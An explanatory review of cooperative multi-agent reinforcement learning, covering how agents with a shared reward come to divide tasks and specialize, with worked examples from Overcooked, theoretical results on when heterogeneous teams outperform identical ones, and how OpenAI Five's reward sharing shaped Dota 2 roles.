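# How teammates with a shared reward come to divide the work and take on different roles

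## What a role is, and why a shared reward does not assign one

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs learn to do a task together by trial and error, and all receive the same reward. These teams often end up dividing the work. For example, one program fetches while another delivers, although nobody assigned those jobs. Biologists study the same pattern in insect colonies and other animal groups, and part of the vocabulary comes from biology. It is less clear whether a program that keeps to one job needs any internal picture of what its teammates will do, and how much of its skill it would keep with different teammates.

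An agent is a program that receives observations and picks actions, usually for one player in a game. Its policy is the rule, now mostly a neural network, that turns the agent's observations into an action or into probabilities over actions. Play is divided into episodes, such as one complete game, and everything resets after each one. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) formally defines the cooperative case, in which every agent acts at each step on its own observations and the team receives a single number, the shared reward, that depends on all the agents' actions together.

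A role is a recognizable pattern of behavior that covers one part of the team's task. Amato's definition includes agents, states, actions, observations and a reward, but not roles, so something else must explain any roles that appear.

### Two cooks, one score

A simplified version of the video game Overcooked is a convenient example. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built it for research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), and *NestRL* (2026) still describes it as a standard benchmark. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. Between them, they must put three onions into a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, transfer it to a dish and carry the dish to the serving counter. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever it faces. Carroll and colleagues scored games of 400 steps.

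Each soup served gives both cooks 20 points, whoever carried it. A cook who stood in a corner all game would get as many points as a partner who did everything.

To speed up learning, Carroll and colleagues added small bonuses for useful intermediate steps: putting an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while soup is cooking, and taking up the soup. They lowered these to zero as training went on. Any claim that roles arose by themselves has to account for the bonuses, because they define the jobs, even though they leave open who does which.

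Some of these cooks learned by self-play, in which copies of the learning policy act as teammates, opponents or both. Controlling all teammates with copies of one network is called parameter sharing. Amato describes it as common in cooperative work, since every agent's experience improves the same network. The terms differ because self-play refers to who an agent practices with, whereas parameter sharing refers to whether teammates have separate networks. They describe the same setup when one network controls both cooks in a two-cook kitchen.

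Teammates that share parameters run copies of the same network, so they can behave differently only if their inputs differ or their behavior is partly random.

### Two jobs, two equally good splits

In a one-decision version of the kitchen, two agents choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to fetch onions or to serve. The team scores 1 if they choose different jobs and 0 if they choose the same one. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) analyze this as the "XOR game" in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Both ways of dividing the jobs earn 1, so the reward gives no reason to prefer either.

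Let α be the probability that the first agent picks onions and β the probability that the second does. The team succeeds when exactly one of them picks onions, which happens with probability α(1 − β) + β(1 − α). If both agents use the same network and receive the same input, β must equal α, and the probability becomes 2α(1 − α). This is at most one half, reached when each agent picks onions half the time. If the shared network is also deterministic, α is either 0 or 1 and the team always fails. More training cannot raise these limits, because they hold for every setting of the network. Two separate networks can succeed every time, with α = 1 and β = 0.

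Amato notes that a cooperative task of this kind always has a best joint policy with no randomness. The coin-tossers need randomness only because they have to use the same policy.

Separate networks still have to find one of the splits. The success rate changes with α at the rate 1 − 2β, so if the second agent leans even slightly towards serving, the first does better by leaning towards onions, which gives the second more reason to serve. When both probabilities are exactly one half, neither agent gains by changing its own, but any small deviation pushes them towards a split. Fu and colleagues prove that this kind of learning can reach a full-score split, and observe that which one it reaches can depend heavily on the networks' starting values. A settled choice among equally good splits is a convention. Agents with opposite conventions can both go for the onions and score nothing.

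Some learning methods cannot represent the tie. In value decomposition, a popular family of methods, each agent rates its own actions, and the method combines these ratings into an estimate for the team. The team's highest-rated joint action must consist of each agent's own highest-rated action. Suppose the first agent rates onions above serving. The method must then rate the split in which that agent serves below the best joint action, although that split also scores 1. If both agents rate their two jobs equally, all four combinations get the same estimate, including the two that score 0. Fu and colleagues prove that no method bound by this condition can reproduce the game's payoffs, whether or not the agents share a network.

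### What breaks the tie

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) tested six existing methods on the two-job game under parameter sharing. When each agent took its top-rated action, all six methods scored 0.0. When the agents sampled their actions at random, all six scored 0.5, the ceiling the formula predicts.

In their remedy, each agent draws a random number and shows it to the others. The numbers put the agents in an order, the order changes what each copy of the network attends to, and the score rises to 1.0. The agents have to show their numbers, because private coin tosses produced the score of 0.5. The numbers also have to be long enough that ties are unlikely. If each of two agents draws k random bits, the draws differ with probability 1 − 2^(−k), so one bit each is no better than guessing, while ten bits each succeed more than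 99.9% of the time. Unstructured noise inside the network did not improve the score.

An even simpler method is to give each agent an identity input, a label in its observations that identifies which agent it is. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this "agent indication" and shows that it allows one network to learn a separate behavior for each agent. The label doesn't need to contain any information about the kitchen. Both copies of the network can follow the same rule, such as "agent 1 fetches onions, agent 2 serves," and do different jobs.

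Teammates running identical networks can often take different roles because their inputs differ. In the Overcooked kitchen, the network's input includes the cook's own position and the direction it faces, so two copies never receive exactly the same input, and a rule such as "whoever is nearer the onions fetches them" yields two jobs. Patil and colleagues found a similar effect in a foraging task where food kept reappearing at random places, where their system did about as well without the ranking as with it. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, likewise found that the measured advantage of teams whose members were free to behave differently disappeared as they gave the agents richer observations, because identical networks could then behave differently anyway.

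Differences that come from the environment may not carry over to a new one, though. Patil and colleagues trained teams on one battle scenario in a StarCraft-like game and tested them on a harder one. The team with the random ranking won 49.7% of the new battles, while teams without it won none. But the team with the ranking won only 83% of battles in the scenario it had trained on, compared with 100% for the others. This is only one pair of scenarios, so the result is suggestive at most.

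Memory can also do it, given some chance difference to remember. Amato points out that copies of one network can act differently because they have observed different histories. Suppose the two agents play the two-job game ten times in a row, and each repeats its own last choice if the last round succeeded and otherwise tosses a coin. On average they first succeed in round two, and after that they never fail. They can expect about 9 points out of 10, compared with 5 if they tossed a coin every round. Without the coin, their histories would stay identical, so memory would not help them choose different jobs.

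Dividing the work gets harder with more agents. If n agents each pick one of n jobs at random, they cover every job with probability n!/nⁿ, which is 22% for three agents and under 4% for five. The number of equally good splits also grows, from 2 for two agents to 6 for three and 120 for five. With five agents, Patil and colleagues could not get training to converge, even with extra rewards to guide learning.

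### Division of labor and specialization

Suppose the two agents with memory forget everything between episodes. In every game they soon settle into different jobs, but chance decides who takes which. They have division of labor, meaning that teammates do different parts of a task within one episode, but not specialization, meaning that one agent keeps to the same part across episodes. Agents can also specialize without dividing the work. If two cooks both do nothing but fetch onions in every game, and so never serve any soup, they are specialized but have no division of labor.

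*Mutualism and division of labour* (Fewell and Bronstein, 2025) makes a similar distinction for animals, treating division of labor as a property of the group and specialization as the degree to which one individual focuses on one task. It does not require specialization to last, so a bee that collects only pollen for a while counts as temporarily specialized. Measurements of division of labor and specialization do not always agree. *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour* reports that in cooperatively breeding cichlid fish, an index of division of labor ranged from nearly 0 in one group to nearly 1 in another, although most size classes of fish were generalists. Only the breeding females, who leaned towards digging, and the breeding males, who leaned towards defense, were moderately specialized.

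For learning agents a common yardstick is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different the teammates' mixes of actions are. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, apply it to Overcooked by counting how often each cook picks up an onion, fills the pot, serves and so on, and turning the counts into proportions. Call these proportions P and Q, and let M be their average. Then

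JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where the sums run over the kinds of action. For two agents the result is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose one cook spends 80% of its actions on onions and 20% on serving, and another does the opposite. Their average mix is 50/50. Each cook's sum is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or 0.542 − 0.264, so the divergence is about 0.28. This figure measures how much you learn about which cook acted from seeing a single action, so it can be low even when each cook gives four-fifths of its effort to one job. At 80/20, even a good guesser is wrong one time in five, and most of the uncertainty remains. Mieczkowski and colleagues count a team as specialist at 0.5 or above, which here takes a split of about 89/11.

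The measure ignores timing. Two cooks who swap jobs halfway through a game score 0 because each did both jobs equally overall, even though they divided the work throughout. Mieczkowski and colleagues compute the measure from a single run after training and call the result specialization. In the stricter sense of these terms, it measures division of labor rather than specialization, because one run cannot show whether a cook would take the same job next time.

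*Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, which models insect colonies, measures how consistently individuals keep the same task. It divides the probability q that an individual repeats its previous task by the probability of a repeat by chance, then subtracts 1. If we apply this measure from one game to the next, the forgetful pair has q = ½. With two equally common jobs, the chance probability is also ½, so the pair scores 0. A pair that always follows its identity labels has q = 1 and scores 1. In a long game, both pairs would score close to 1 on the Jensen–Shannon measure, so it would barely distinguish them.

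### Where a role comes from

Some roles are built into the agent. Soldier termites have heads shaped for defense, and an individual's abilities largely determine its job. The environment can also limit roles. In one of Carroll and colleagues' kitchen layouts, neither cook can deliver a soup alone, and where a cook stands limits which jobs it can do. Other roles come from a designer, who might write a script that sends the first cook to the onions or subtract points whenever that cook touches a dish. The remaining roles come from learning, when the reward allows several ways to divide the work and training settles on one. Real systems combine these sources. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program trained to play a five-a-side video game. The program combined characters with unique abilities, hand-written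 rules for buying equipment, and learned play.

If the same team is trained again from different starting values and the agents trade jobs, neither their abilities nor a script can have fixed who did what. If the same split comes back every time, the result is harder to interpret, because the agents may have learned that one split is better. In another of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, for example, one cook is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver. One split therefore earns a higher shared reward, though the cooks still have to discover which.

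That discovery runs into the credit assignment problem, which is to work out which agent's actions caused a shared result. *COSAC* (2026), a training method for agents that act in sequence, starts from the observation that a single team reward does not fully determine the answer. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that if training gives every agent the same final reward, it updates them all as if they had contributed equally, even when one did most of the work.

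## When dividing the work beats everyone doing everything

Dividing the work can leave teammates idle. A cook who only fetches onions has nothing to do when the pots are full, and a cook who only serves has to wait for soup. Two cooks who each make whole soups avoid this, though they may get in each other's way. Two papers from 2025 try to predict which arrangement earns more reward. Amir and colleagues look at how the reward combines the agents' efforts, while Mieczkowski and colleagues look at how many agents the workplace allows to do each step at once.

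### How the reward adds up effort

Suppose N agents face M tasks, and each agent has one unit of effort to spread over them. Write r_ij for the effort that agent i puts into task j. These numbers form the effort matrix A, with one row for each agent and one column for each task. An inner rule T_j turns column j into a score for task j. An outer rule U then combines the task scores into the team's reward:

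R(A) = U(T₁(a₁), …, T_M(a_M)),

where a_j is column j. Both rules ignore the order of their inputs, and neither ever gives a lower result for more effort.

A homogeneous team is one in which every row is the same, so that each agent splits its effort in the same way. Amir and colleagues define the heterogeneity gain as

ΔR = R_het − R_hom,

the best reward the team can get when the rows may differ, minus the best it can get when they must be identical.

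Two agents do better by dividing two tasks between them when the inner rule is "max" and the outer rule is "mean". Each task's score is the largest effort either agent puts into it, as in a search where one finder is enough. If both agents put c into the first task and 1 − c into the second, the tasks score c and 1 − c, which average ½ whatever c is. If each agent puts all its effort into a different task, both tasks score 1 and the average rises to 1, a gain of ½.

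If the inner rule is also "mean" and the agents can divide their effort freely, each task scores the average effort put into it. The two scores always add up to 1, so the team gets ½ no matter who does what, even if both agents specialize completely. The gain is therefore 0, which means that the team doesn't need specialization to get the best reward, not that specialization hurts.

### Three theorems about curvature

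The general result depends on how the two rules respond to unevenness. One list of numbers majorizes another with the same total if, for every k, its k largest entries add up to at least as much as the other's. For example, (1, 0) majorizes (½, ½). A function is Schur-convex if it never falls when a list becomes more uneven in this sense, strictly Schur-convex if it always rises, and Schur-concave if it never rises. Max is Schur-convex, since it gives 1 for (1, 0) and ½ for (½, ½). Min is Schur-concave, since it gives 0 and ½ for the same lists. The mean gives ½ for both lists and is both Schur-convex and Schur-concave.

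By Theorem 3.1, ΔR > 0 if every T_j is strictly Schur-convex and U rises whenever any task score rises, except when every best identical allocation puts the whole team on a single task. If a best identical allocation uses several tasks, the team can keep the total effort on each task the same but concentrate it in as few agents as possible. This makes the columns more uneven, which raises the scores.

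Theorem 3.2 covers the opposite curvature and shows that if every T_j is Schur-concave, then ΔR = 0 for any outer rule. The proof reverses the same step by giving every agent the team's average effort on each task, which doesn't lower any task score.

Theorem 3.3 concerns the outer rule U and also requires that the task scores are never negative, are zero where there is no effort, and always add up to the same constant C. If U is strictly Schur-convex, then ΔR = 0, because U is largest when one task has the entire score, (C, 0, …, 0), and identical agents can achieve that by all working on the same task.

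A team therefore does better with different roles when one agent's concentrated effort achieves more than the same effort spread over several agents, and the team needs every task covered. Many inner rules have the form Σ g(r_ij), and for these, concentrated effort achieves more when g curves upwards. With g(r) = r², one agent's full unit of effort counts 1, while two half units count ¼ each, or ½ together. The same is true of any job where half the effort achieves less than half the result.

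Teammates can also gain from taking different roles when they can't split their effort between tasks. With "mean" inside and "min" outside, the team earns only as much as its worst-covered task. Two agents who can split their effort between two tasks gain nothing from differing. But if each must put everything into one task, identical agents leave the other undone and score 0, while different agents score ½. Amir and colleagues give two examples. In Colonel Blotto, a game in which commanders spread troops over battlefields, only the total number of troops on each field matters, so commanders with identical plans do as well as any others. In a foraging game, an agent can stand on only one item at a time. If one agent is enough to lift an item, identical agents collect one item per step, while different agents collect as many as there are agents or items, whichever is fewer.

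The two-job game is another all-or-nothing case, with "max" inside and "min" outside. Without randomness, its gain is 1.

### Goals, tag and football

Amir and colleagues tested the predictions by training two kinds of team under the same reward, one with a separate network for each agent and one with a single shared network. They measured the gain as the first team's reward minus the second's.

The first experiments used the bare allocation game, where agents see nothing and act once. With two agents, two tasks and divisible effort, theory predicts a gain of ½ when "max" is inside and "min" or "mean" is outside. Training produced gains of 0.504 and 0.496 respectively, and the other seven combinations of min, mean and max came within about 0.003 of zero. With four agents and four tasks, the predicted gain rises to 0.75, and training reached 0.69 and 0.72.

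The next two games involve movement. In goal capture, two agents steer towards two goals, and an agent's effort on a goal depends on how close it is to that goal compared with the other one. In tag, two chasers pursue two scripted escapees among obstacles, and a chaser's effort on an escapee is 0 until it catches that escapee and 1 afterwards. The theory's predictions for the two games differ because effort is divisible in goal capture and all-or-nothing in tag. The table gives means and standard deviations over nine training runs.

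| Outer rule | Inner rule | Predicted gain, divisible | Measured in goal capture | Predicted gain, all-or-nothing | Measured in tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min | max | 0.5 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 1 | 3.47 ± 0.23 |
| mean | max | 0.5 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.36 ± 1.44 |
| min | mean | 0 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.68 ± 0.24 |
| mean | mean | 0 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0 | −0.02 ± 0.06 |
| max | max | 0 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0 | −0.30 ± 0.15 |

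Tag gives rewards at every time step, so its gains can exceed 1, and only their signs can usefully be compared with the theory. The most informative row is "min" outside with "mean" inside, where the theory predicts a gain only when effort is indivisible, and the results match. The tag result for "mean" outside with "max" inside is much weaker than its positive sign suggests, because its standard deviation is four times its mean.

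The agents' paths in goal capture show where the gain comes from. With "max" inside and "min" outside, agents sharing a network headed for the midpoint between the goals, where each agent counts as half-covering both goals. Agents with separate networks split up and took one goal each.

The football test was a drill with two learning agents, a ball and a scripted opponent. The researchers added their two-stage reward to an ordinary football reward, so the theory covered only part of the agents' total reward. The versions with "max" inside, which let one agent go for the ball while the other blocked the opponent, produced gains of 1.76 and 1.18. Two control rewards, where the theory predicts no gain, produced 0.01 and −0.08. These results are encouraging, but they come from one drill with six training runs per reward.

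These experiments compare networks, whereas the theorems compare behavior. That is why the gain from separate networks in goal capture dwindled when Amir and colleagues let the agents sense each other from farther away. Covering both goals was still worth as much, but the team no longer needed separate networks to do it.

### Searching for rewards that favor roles

The same paper introduces an algorithm, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), that looks for environments where teams earn more reward when their agents differ. It trains one team whose agents have separate networks and another whose agents share a network, then measures the gap between their rewards. It adjusts the environment's settings to widen the gap, and repeats. To choose each adjustment, it uses the simulator's derivatives to calculate how a small change in each setting would alter both rewards, so the simulator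 must be differentiable. Adjusting the settings to narrow the gap instead finds environments where identical agents are good enough.

For this the researchers needed rules that they could bend gradually. One family they used is the softmax, a weighted average in which a number t, the temperature, controls how much weight the largest inputs get. At t = 0 it is the ordinary mean. Large positive values bring it close to max, and large negative values bring it close to min. When there are as many tasks as agents, and the outer temperature is zero or below, the gain is zero for an inner temperature t ≤ 0 and at least

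eᵗ/(eᵗ + N − 1) − 1/N

for t > 0. With two agents, t = 2 guarantees a gain of about 0.38, and the guarantee approaches ½ as t grows.

In goal capture, HetGPS started with plain averages for both rules and pushed the inner rule towards max and the outer rule towards min, as the theorems predict. It also recovered from a deliberately bad start, with temperatures of −5 for the inner rule and +5 for the outer. After 100 million frames of training, the temperatures averaged about +23 and −17 over three runs. The search increased training time by about a quarter. These results support the theory, but the search covered only rules whose curvature the researchers had made adjustable. It could not show, for example, that a narrow corridor matters more than the reward.

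### Pots and doorways

In Overcooked, onions count the same whoever fetches them, and a cook can split its time between jobs as it likes over a game. If the inner rule just adds up effort, Theorem 3.2 gives zero gain from dividing the work. If specialists do better, the reason must be the floor plan, including its corridors, the equipment or the difficulty of learning.

Mieczkowski and colleagues borrow from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science for how much faster a program runs on several processors. If a fraction f of the work can be sped up by a factor s and the rest has to run in sequence, the total speed-up is 1/((1 − f) + f/s). For a team, the calculation goes subtask by subtask:

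S = 1 / Σ fᵢ/min(N, cᵢ).

Here N is the number of agents, fᵢ is the share of time a lone agent spends on subtask i, and cᵢ is the number of agents who can do that subtask at once. The task's parallelizability, S, is how many times faster a team of generalists could work than one agent. Agents have less reason to specialize the closer S is to N.

Suppose a cook working alone spends 60% of the time at the pot and 40% elsewhere. If the kitchen has only one pot, two generalists work 1/(0.6/1 + 0.4/2) = 1.25 times as fast as one. With enough pots and space for both, they work 1/(0.6/2 + 0.4/2) = 2 times as fast.

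Suppose a soup takes a lone cook 100 seconds, 60 of them at the pot. In the one-pot kitchen, two generalists do their 40 seconds of other work side by side and then use the pot one after the other, so two soups take 160 seconds instead of 200, which is the speed-up of 1.25. If one cook works only at the pot and the other does everything else, and handing over takes no time, a soup comes out every 60 seconds, a speed-up of about 1.67. A second pot raises the generalists' speed-up to 2, but the specialists' stays at about 1.67 because the cook with the shorter job still waits 20 seconds of every minute.

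Generalists can also avoid the queue by staggering their work so that one is at the pot while the other is elsewhere. They then finish a soup every 60 seconds, just as the specialists do. The formula doesn't account for this because, like Amdahl's law, it assumes that the stages don't overlap. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and say that their model doesn't cover cooks who switch roles or cases where specialists and generalists do equally well. So a low S shows that a simple generalist strategy will be slow, but a well-timed one may not be.

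### Three thousand kitchens

To test the formula, Mieczkowski and colleagues generated 3,200 Overcooked kitchens from 14 floor plans, varying the workstations, their positions and the recipe. In each kitchen they trained a pair of cooks five times and kept the pair with the highest reward. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how differently the two cooks behaved.

At the threshold of 0.5, 74.9% of teams counted as specialists. Scores were above 0.9 for 48.9% of teams and below 0.1 for another 22.3%, so the cooks tended to specialize either almost completely or hardly at all.

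As expected, average divergence was higher in kitchens with one pot (0.77) than in those with two (0.57), and it rose with narrow passages that many routes run through, from 0.61 in the most open floor plans to 0.86 in the most constricted. The total number of workstations made no significant difference. Divergence averaged 0.54 for recipes with one ingredient, 0.73 for those with two and 0.67 for those with three. The kind of ingredient seems to matter more than the number, since soups of one onion and one tomato averaged 0.82 and soups of two onions only 0.65.

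The formula predicted specialization only moderately well. Parallelizability and divergence had a correlation of −0.486, so S accounted for about a quarter of the variation. A statistical classifier using S sorted teams into specialists and generalists with 74.2% accuracy, roughly the score for guessing "specialist" every time. Its labels were still somewhat informative, since 93% of the teams it labeled specialist were specialists, but only 46% of those it labeled generalist were generalists. Many pairs specialized in kitchens where the formula predicted they would be generalists.

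Kitchen size may have been one reason. Larger grids correlated with more specialization (0.383), even after the researchers controlled for pots and passages. The "big room" floor plan averaged 0.73, compared with 0.60 for "cramped room".

The second experiment therefore fixed the grid at 5 × 5 and combined six divider layouts, one or two pots, four arrangements of the workstations, and soups of one, two or three onions. The researchers trained pairs ten times on each of the 144 combinations. Of the 140 best-performing pairs that remained after exclusions, 81 (58%) were specialists and 59 were generalists. Divergence averaged 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. It averaged 0.75 in the layout with a long divider and between 0.30 and 0.40 in the other five.

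Once size was removed as a factor, the correlation strengthened to −0.667 and the classifier's accuracy rose to 90.9%. That accuracy probably comes from very few cases, because the reported figures exactly match 10 correct answers out of 11. The effects of the pots and the long divider are better evidence for the theory.

A later paper, *Resource bottlenecks determine when human and machine teams decide to specialise* (2026), extends the idea to people. In seven large experiments with pairs of humans and pairs of learning agents, bottlenecks predicted specialization for both. Some differences between the humans and the agents came from biases in how the agents learn. Others arose because the agents avoided a bottleneck by timing their actions more precisely than people could, as the staggered cooks would have to do.

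### Bigger rooms, more specialists

In the third experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues tested whether kitchen size alone can produce specialists. They started with a kitchen where the best strategy was for both cooks to do everything, with a divergence of 0. They enlarged it in steps to make seven sizes, adding only empty space, so the best strategy never changed. The cooks could explore the extra space in one version but not in the other. They used two recipes and trained the cooks ten times for each combination of size, version and recipe, for 280 runs in total.

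For three-onion soup in kitchens with extra space to explore, the average divergence rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, and the reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. The cooks became more specialized even though generalists would have been faster there. When the cooks could not enter the extra space, the reward also fell by about half, from 13.7 to 6.5. Divergence was 0.71 in the largest kitchen, higher than in the smallest, but it followed no steady trend in between. For one-onion soup with space to explore, divergence rose from 0.75 to 1.00, while the reward fell only slightly, from 24.8 to 24.3.

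Mieczkowski and colleagues' explanation is that a specialist has less to learn. It needs to learn only a few routes and interactions, while a generalist must learn the whole recipe and decide at each moment which step comes next. As the number of possible situations grows, training is more likely to stop at two simple policies that together cover the task than to reach two that each cover all of it.

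The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The trend in divergence for three-onion soup rests on seven averages and only just reaches statistical significance. Several of the larger kitchens also lost runs because the cooks never learned to do anything useful, and one kitchen lost half its runs this way. Specialization may not have caused the fall in reward, since poor learning could have both lowered the reward and narrowed the cooks' behavior.

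Chance can narrow behavior too. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) follows identical learners that compete under four kinds of market conditions. One learner won a few early rounds in rising markets, and over 500 iterations its weight on that condition grew from 0.25 to 0.82. Others came to specialize in other conditions in the same way. These learners were rivals, but small early leanings have a similar effect on teammates with a shared reward, as in the two-job game. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' Overcooked experiments, the cooks had an additional push from bonuses for useful steps during the first quarter of training, so they could form habits before the reward depended on finished soups alone.

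### Movement, learning cost and a missing specialist

The two theories explain different things, and neither covers everything that determines whether roles help the team. The theorems of Amir and colleagues don't account for how agents move from place to place. An agent that has to cross a room to change tasks may do better to stay put, even when the reward doesn't depend on who does what. They list the effect of movement, and of the environment's other dynamics, as an open question. Mieczkowski and colleagues do include path lengths, passages and workstations, but they measure success by how fast the team completes a task, so their theory doesn't cover rewards that depend on coverage or concentration in other ways. Their formula also leaves out the effort of coordinating, which may grow with the size of the team.

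The theories also measure differences between teammates in different ways. Two cooks who each make whole soups may be doing different things at any given moment, such as one chopping onions while the other serves. They are then a heterogeneous team in the terms of the effort matrix. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does not account for timing, so they count as generalists over a full game. An environment can therefore require two agents to act differently at each moment without giving either a permanent role.

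Neither calculation includes how much agents have to learn or how long it takes, which can favor either dividing the work or having everyone do everything. Specialists seem to do better in large kitchens because they have less to learn. But in the allocation game with eight agents and eight tasks, Amir and colleagues found that separate networks sometimes did worse than a shared one. When the reward required everyone to pick the same task, the measured gain was −0.75 instead of the predicted 0 because eight separate networks took longer to converge on one task, though more training closed the gap.

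Both theories also assume that the agents are equally able, and neither accounts for losing one. Suppose specialists serve 10% more soup than generalists, but one cook drops out in a fraction p of games. A lone generalist still makes half the usual amount, while a lone specialist who cannot switch jobs makes nothing. The specialists then serve more on average only if 1.1(1 − p) > (1 − p) + p/2, which means p must be below one in six. With a larger speed advantage, they could tolerate more dropouts. Teams that have not practiced together face the related risk of a poor mix of teammates, which *Too Many Specialists* (Panny, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) links to inefficiencies and bottlenecks.

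### Why finding specialists doesn't settle the question

When trained agents specialize, specialization isn't necessarily the best strategy, even though training rewards success. Specialists and generalists may earn the same reward, as with the two averages. The specialists may be stuck, like the two cooks, who would do better if they changed together but can't improve by changing alone. Or the agents may have stopped at the simplest policy that worked. Choosing the best of five or ten runs helps only if at least one run found the better strategy.

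Teammates may behave very differently without dividing the work usefully. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trained small language models to play Overcooked in a kitchen where each cook could reach everything. The pair earned a high reward, but one cook spent about 69% of its choices on loading onions and the other spent about 72% of its choices waiting. Most measures of difference would classify the two as specialists, even though one was mostly idle.

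The better test keeps the kitchen the same and compares the specialists with the best generalists anyone can train or write by hand. The third Overcooked experiment comes close because, unlike in most published experiments, the researchers knew the best strategy in advance.

Training can also miss a division of labor that would help. *Feedback Attribution Determines Representation Geometry* trained agents in a game called Tribal Village. Agents rewarded for their own results developed internal network patterns that distinguished their roles. That separation collapsed when the researchers changed only the feedback, giving every agent the team's average. If a team with a shared reward shows no roles, roles may not have been useful for the task, or the reward may have carried too little information about each agent's contribution.

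## Which parts of the support and carry roles OpenAI Five learned

Unlike the two cooks in Overcooked, who have the same abilities, teammates in the video game Dota 2 differ from the start, and human players have strong customs about who does what. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none on April 13, 2019, and OpenAI (2019) retired it as a competitor two days later. Its characters divided the work in ways that experienced players mostly recognized and sometimes found surprising. But programmers had hand-coded parts of those roles, and for at least part of the training the reward was only partly shared.

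### Carries, supports and wards

Two teams of five play Dota 2, and each player controls one character, called a hero. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. Computer-controlled creatures march along three paths, called lanes, that connect the bases. Heroes earn gold mainly by landing the killing blow on these creatures and on enemy heroes, and they spend it on equipment. They also gain experience, which unlocks stronger abilities.

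Some heroes benefit far more from gold than others. Cook, Summerville and Colton (2017), in *Off The Beaten Lane*, give the example of a hero that can attack five targets at once, so equipment that adds damage may be worth five times as much to it. They use "core" for a hero that becomes powerful late in the game, and "support" for a hero whose spells make it strong early. The carry is the core that the team relies on most in the late game. Carvalho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Vision for MOBA Analytics*, describe the usual competitive line-up as a carry, two other cores and two supports.

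The carry customarily has first claim on the gold. *Embracing AWKWARD! Real-time Adjustment of Reactive Plans Using Social Norms* (2022) calls this a social norm and adds that supports sometimes break it to strengthen themselves. Supports also buy most of the wards, cheap items that reveal the area around them. A team can see most of the map only where it has a hero, building or ward nearby, so a ward helps all five players although only one pays for it.

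### Five copies of one network

Berner and colleagues controlled all five heroes with copies of a single network of about 159 million parameters. Each copy had its own memory and at every step received about 16,000 values describing the game. These values were nearly the same for all five copies because Dota 2 shows each player whatever any teammate can see. The few that differed included the terrain around the hero, its previous action and its distance from other units.

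An extra input identified the hero that each copy controlled. This input was more informative than an identity label from 1 to 5, because the network computed it from its observations of the hero. One set of parameters could therefore contain a rule such as "a hero with these abilities stays near the carry". Each copy also chose its actions at random from the network's output probabilities, and the copies' separate memories could become different over time. Berner and colleagues did not test how much each of these factors contributed to the differences in behavior.

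When OpenAI announced the system in June 2018, it said that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel (OpenAI, 2018). The final version came closer to having one, because it had a step called the cross-hero pool. Before the inputs reached the memory, this step compared a quarter of the processed values across the five copies of the network and gave every copy the largest value in each position. Berner and colleagues added it so that a copy could respond to the few inputs that only a teammate received, such as the teammate's last action. The pool did not let a copy read its teammates' memories. The copies had little need for messages about the current state of the game, since each could already observe its teammates' positions, health and gold.

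### Team spirit

The reward covered much more than winning. Heroes also received points for gold, experience, destroyed buildings and other signs of progress, and lost points for dying. Berner and colleagues used a setting called team spirit, written τ, to control how far teammates shared these points. If hero i earns a raw reward ρ_i, and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, the hero's final reward is

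r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. With τ = 0.3, that hero gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and each teammate gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The five rewards still add up to 1. The reward is fully shared, with all five heroes getting the same amount, only when τ = 1.

The formula also determines when a support gains by giving up gold. Suppose a support can take some gold and earn a raw reward of 1, or leave it to the carry, who would earn a raw reward of v. The support gets 1 − 0.8τ if it takes the gold and 0.2τv if it leaves it, so leaving it is better for the support only if v is greater than (1 − 0.8τ)/(0.2τ).

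| Team spirit τ | Earner's share | Each teammate's share | Leaving the gold pays if the carry earns more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | never pays |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 12.7 times as much |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 times as much |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 times as much |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | the same amount |

The table covers only rewards that go to individual heroes. Winning gave all five heroes 5 points each, and destroying a tower also rewarded all five. Averaging doesn't change these shared rewards, so a support had some reason to help the carry win even at τ = 0. Each unit of gold gave the hero who earned it 0.006 points. At τ = 1, the points for gold depended only on the team's total, so giving gold to the carry could help only through what the carry did with it afterwards.

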